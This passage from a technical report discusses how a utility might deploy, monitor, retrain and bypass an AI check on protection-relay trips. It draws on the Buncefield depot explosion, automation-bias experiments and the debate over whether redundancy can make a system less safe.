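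Nobody can review a 6 ms decision as it is made, but people can still oversee the check by approving its limits beforehand, examining its decisions after each event and switching it off. The check has to fail safely without human action, which is another reason to release a blocked trip with a simple timer. The operator can use the comparison with a fixed rule described earlier to decide whether the task needs AI at all.

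## Putting the check into service without over-relying on it

A utility can give a check its powers one at a time, adding each new power after gaining experience with a weaker one. PSRC recommends running in monitoring mode for a period, starting at non-critical substations, and making regular comparisons with a scheme that does not use AI. It sets no numerical conditions for moving to the next stage, so the conditions in the table are only suggestions.

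### From shadow operation to authority to block

| Step | Condition for starting | Record to keep | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The final hardware has passed its tests, and nothing connects the check to the breaker | Waveforms, verdict and response time for every pickup | The check crashes, answers late or gives no verdict |
| Warnings to staff | Over an agreed number of real faults, the check would have wrongly blocked no more than the agreed number | Each warning, what staff did about it and what they found | Staff leave warnings unread, or most warnings turn out to be wrong |
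| Bounded delay | A separate timer releases the trip, and the total clearance time stays within the limit | The length of each delay, and whether the relay still detected a fault at the end | The timer fails a test, or a delayed trip exceeds the clearance limit |
| Authority to block | Tests show that backup clears the kinds of fault the check tends to block, and the expected attacks justify the risk | Every blocked trip and its cause | One wrongful block, or backup protection out of service |

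The warning step also carries some risk. The breaker opens long before the operator can read a warning that the trip was probably false. If the warning is wrong and the operator believes it, they may reconnect a line that still has a fault.

Suppose a fleet of relays clears 1,000 real faults. At the earlier estimate of one false trip for every 18 correct operations, it also trips falsely about 56 times. If the check flags half of the false trips and 0.5 per cent of the needed trips, staff receive 28 correct warnings and 5 wrong ones. If it flags 2.4 per cent of the needed trips, the upper limit from the microgrid test, the number of wrong warnings rises to 24. Staff should therefore look at the waveforms before they reconnect a line, even if the check has a good record.

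For the reasons given earlier, most utilities should probably go no further on an ordinary line than letting the check delay a trip for a limited time. A utility that wants the check to block trips could start on a line with two independent main relays and let the check supervise only one. If the check wrongly blocks that relay, the other still trips the line. This arrangement would not prevent every false trip, because the unsupervised relay could also cause one.

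Even a good check makes an occasional error, so a single wrongful block does not prove that the check is bad. But returning to the delay does little harm while engineers look for the cause, so staff should be able to do it with one switch and without waiting for a meeting.

### Reviewing disagreements

A fleet of 300 relays with one fault each per year would have about 300 needed trips and 17 false ones. With the better error rate above, the check would disagree with the relays about ten times a year, and engineers can examine each case in detail. They should also examine the cases where the two agree, because a shared sensor error can lead both to the same wrong answer. In total, there would be about six pickups a week to examine.

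The reviewer should decide what happened before seeing the check's verdict, as when labelling old recordings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, summarises earlier research which found that deciding first reduces over-reliance on machine advice. Explanations also reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. When a neural network's explanation is a highlighted stretch of waveform, it is hard to check, so reviewers should probably see it last.

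These reviews also supply the labels for retraining. If a reviewer accepted half of the 24 wrong warnings in the example, 12 real faults would enter the training data as attacks, and the next version of the network would learn to block similar faults.

### Drift, retraining and the bypass

A check can become less accurate when the grid around it changes, even if its software stays the same. A new solar park or a replacement current transformer can alter the waveforms the check receives. CISA's guidance lists drifting process models among the risks of using AI in operational technology. PSRC warns that a scheme trained only on one line's recordings may need retraining whenever the grid's layout changes, and that retraining could take the relay out of service.

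Waiting for errors is too slow to detect drift. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 km of high-voltage lines in China, or one for every 310 km. At that rate, a 30 km line has a fault about once in ten years, and its check could be unfit for most of that time before anyone noticed.

The utility therefore needs to watch quantities it can measure every day, such as the noise in each current and the mismatch between the two ends of a healthy line. Stewart and colleagues describe a practical way to set the alarm limits, in which the Californian engineers ran their monitor on equipment known to be healthy, counted how often each percentage difference between readings occurred over several days, and chose limits from those counts. Before a planned change to the grid, engineers can simulate the new layout and run the existing check on it. If wrongful blocks increase, the affected lines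 should go back to shadow operation.

Retraining effectively produces a new device. The utility should number each version, record its training data and approver, and keep the old version ready to reinstall. The new version can then run in shadow operation alongside the old one.

Field recordings used for testing should be kept separate from those used for training, but their scarcity encourages reuse. PSRC points out that a designer who changes a model after seeing its test results has in effect trained on the test data, and the next result will look too good. If the utility set aside half of a year's 300 faults for testing, a version that wrongly blocked none of those 150 would have an upper limit of 2 per cent on its rate of wrong blocks. A blocking check needs a far lower rate, so the test would have to draw on several years of faults.

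A bypass switch removes the check and leaves the relay to trip as it did before. CISA lists bypasses of safety processes as a risk. The switch should be physical, so that nobody can operate it over the network. Its position should be visible on the panel and in the control room, with an alarm that repeats until somebody restores the check. Each use needs a name, a reason and an end date.

### Buncefield

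On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. The tank had a level gauge with three alarms and, set above the alarm levels, an independent high-level switch that was supposed to close the inlet valves. *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators responsible for major accident hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes how both devices failed.

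At 03:05 the gauge stuck. Its display stayed at the same level while the tank kept filling, so the reading never reached any alarm level. The supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before acting, and none came. The independent switch did not respond either. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody. The fire lasted five days. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

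Staff had disabled the switch without knowing it. In normal use, the tank's floating lid rose, lifted a weight and set off the alarm circuit. Raising a test lever set off the circuit without moving the weight. The lever also had a lower position because the same model could detect low levels in other tanks, but on this tank that position disabled the switch. The manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever in its normal position, but the installers thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. A routine test could therefore confirm that the alarm circuit worked but leave the tank unprotected, because the lever could stay in or fall into the disabled position afterwards.

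The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, adds that staff had given up logging the regular faults, and that operators said the switch did not work even though maintenance tests indicated that it did.

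The depot tolerated faults in each device because it had the other. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, but the switch was often out of action, which made the depot depend more on the gauge. Managers never considered the two together. Tank 912 had operated for about three months in 2004 with a switch that staff knew was broken, and a busy neighbouring tank had no switch for at least nine months.

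The supervisors distrusted the gauge enough to bring an alarm clock into the control room, and one of them asked for a backup switch, so calling them complacent would be too simple. Waiting for alarms was probably one way of coping with 12-hour shifts, a display that showed only one tank in full at a time, and a lack of control over the flow in two of the three pipelines.

A validation layer could have detected the stuck gauge by comparing its reading with the flow into the tank. The flow was 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, and the tank's capacity was 6,000 cubic metres. If no petrol was leaving the tank, the contents should have risen by about 2 per cent of capacity every 15 minutes, so a constant reading would have stood out long before 05:37. The official report says later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm for this kind of mismatch. An account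 published by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, says the installed system already had a similar function, but nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912.

### Signs of over-reliance

The operators who read a relay check's warnings, the engineers who maintain the line and the managers who read the check's record can all come to rely on it too much.

| Form | How it shows | Countermeasure |
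|---|---|---|
| Operators stop questioning the verdict | They acknowledge warnings within seconds, without opening the waveforms, and almost never overrule one | Require a judgement before showing the verdict, and include wrong verdicts in drills |
| Engineers loosen settings or postpone repairs | Change requests mention the check as a reason, and defects stay open longer on lines that have one | Approve a change only if it would be acceptable with the check switched off |
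| Backup protection is neglected | Backup tests are overdue, or its delays have grown | Withdraw the authority to block when a backup test is overdue |
| A quiet record passes for proof | Reports give months without an error but not the number of faults | Report the number of decisions and the upper limit on the error rate |

Stewart and colleagues suggest installing an inexpensive monitor beside old relays, which "defers the redesign and installation of new protection" until resources are available. In their scheme, daily health reports also restart the maintenance interval for each component the monitor covers. Both uses are reasonable if the monitor actually tests the component. But a temporary arrangement can become permanent, so every postponement should have an end date that somebody checks.

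A year with few faults on a single line provides little evidence of how reliable the check is. If the line had one fault and the check confirmed the trip, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of wrongful blocks is 95 per cent. After five faults without an error, the limit is still 45 per cent.

PSRC also warns that a scheme that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could still cause dozens of errors a day if utilities used it across a major grid. That many errors would require tens of thousands of decisions a day, so the warning applies more to a detector that runs continuously than to one that acts only at pickup.

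### Experiments on people who receive automated advice

Research on over-reliance usually starts from a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They distinguish complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little, from automation bias, in which people give its advice too much weight. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, which is normal in a control room. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) summarises later work that also found automation bias in people with only one task. Studies disagree on whether time pressure increases or decreases reliance on the machine.

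*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

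Other studies found much less over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 per cent of 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system, as did 3.9 per cent of cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a pilot study, clinicians, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less (*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*). The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, whether correct or incorrect.

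The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the task and the people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. If an operator can accept a warning with one click but has to fill in a form to dispute it, the utility should expect few disputes.

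Alberdi (2009) argues that complacency is often the wrong explanation for such errors. They may instead come from complex reasoning under uncertainty and depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. The conduct of the supervisors at Buncefield fits this view better than the idea that they had stopped caring.

### How far this applies to a decision made in milliseconds

Automation bias can affect an operator deciding whether to reconnect a line after a trip, or an engineer labelling an event for retraining. Both have time to consider the machine's answer, much as a radiologist does. The bias cannot affect the trip itself, because the breaker acts before anyone reads the verdict. None of these experiments describes that decision.

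The findings apply less well to the slower forms of over-reliance. An organisation decides over months to postpone a repair or neglect backup protection, often under pressure to cut costs, and an experiment with 50 images does not reproduce that process. Accident reports such as the one on Buncefield are better evidence, although they describe only the cases that went wrong.

Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, whereas a good check would err much less often. People probably find it harder to stay alert for an error they have never seen. Hardly any evidence comes from grid operators, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". The experiments are a good reason for a utility to test its own staff, but it cannot use them to predict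 how often those staff will accept a wrong verdict.

### Whether redundancy can make a system less safe

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure for three reasons. An added component can defeat the whole system, as when a fire in an extra engine destroys an aircraft or an added guard works for the attackers. People may make less effort when they believe others will do the job (shirking). An organisation that feels safer may take more risks (overcompensation).

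Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown a possibility, and that its importance depends on numbers nobody has. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with versions in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, and any one of them can stop the attack, the chance of success is

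1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards comes entirely from subtracting. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and evidently do not find them useless. He also points out that a larger force can work in pairs, which makes it harder for a single traitor to do damage. He recommends measuring the effect in exercises that use mock attackers and are designed by people outside the guard force.

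*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Insider threats made additional guards counterproductive, and shirking worsened this effect. Overcompensation did not backfire on its own, but it left the system vulnerable to a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers, Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, and Carroll argued that redundancy's most important effect is making people feel safe.

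The same combination of overcompensation and common errors can affect a relay check. In the earlier invented example, the relay tripped falsely in 2 per cent of harmless disturbances, and the check let 5 per cent of those trips through. Suppose engineers trust the check and so make the relay more sensitive, which raises the relay's false-trip rate to 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | False trips, original settings | False trips, more sensitive settings |
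|---|---|---|
| Relay alone, or check bypassed | 2% | 10% |
| Relay and check, independent errors | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Relay and check, 30% of the relay's false trips shared | 0.67% | 3.35% |

If the more sensitive relay and its check err independently, together they still do better than the original relay did alone. If they share errors, they do worse, and with the check bypassed, the relay trips falsely five times as often as the original did. The engineers may have had a good reason for the change, since a more sensitive relay detects more weak faults. But the line then depends on the check, which no longer just supplements protection that was sound without it.

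Sagan's argument gives a utility a reason to keep the relay's settings fixed and to measure whether maintenance gets worse after it adds a second check, but it does not show that the utility should avoid the check. A simple way to measure this would be to compare open defects and overdue tests on lines with and without a check.

### Proof tests and drills

A proof test should send signals through the same path as a real event. The test lever at Buncefield set off the alarm circuit without moving the weight, so it did not test the part that sensed the petrol. For a relay check, a technician can inject a recording of a real fault and a falsified recording at the measurement inputs and confirm that only the real fault opens a test breaker.

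The test also has to confirm that the equipment is back in service. Once the technician has removed the test leads and returned every switch to its normal position, someone in the control room should verify that the bypass is off and the check is sending its regular signal. Equipment designed so that it cannot stay in a disabled position is better still. After the explosion, the manufacturer of the Buncefield switch added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below its normal position.

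The COMAH Competent Authority found that independent audits at Buncefield had established only whether a system existed and did not test whether staff used it or whether it worked. An auditor of a relay check should watch a proof test and trace a few disagreements from the past year from the waveform to the repair.

Staff drills should include events where the check gives a wrong verdict. A review of AI in sepsis care recommends similar training for doctors, in which they make their own assessment first and practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice (*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*). The score should count both the wrong verdicts staff accept and the correct ones they overrule. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure catching AI errors together with leaving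 correct output alone. If the check is wrong about three of a drill's ten events, an operator who accepts every verdict gets seven out of ten but catches none of the errors. An operator who rejects every verdict catches all three errors but wrongly overrules the other seven verdicts.

The utility should also operate regularly with the check switched off. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have shown that handing a task back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Staff could bypass a relay check for a week each quarter and review any events without its verdicts. A water works could run its pumps on the fallback instead of the learned controller for a few hours each month, which would also show whether the fallback still works.

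Before each drill, engineers should confirm on paper that the relay and its backup meet every requirement without the check. If they cannot, or if the control room objects that the line is unsafe with the check bypassed, the check has become part of the line's basic protection. The utility must then fix whatever the check was compensating for before relying on the check again.
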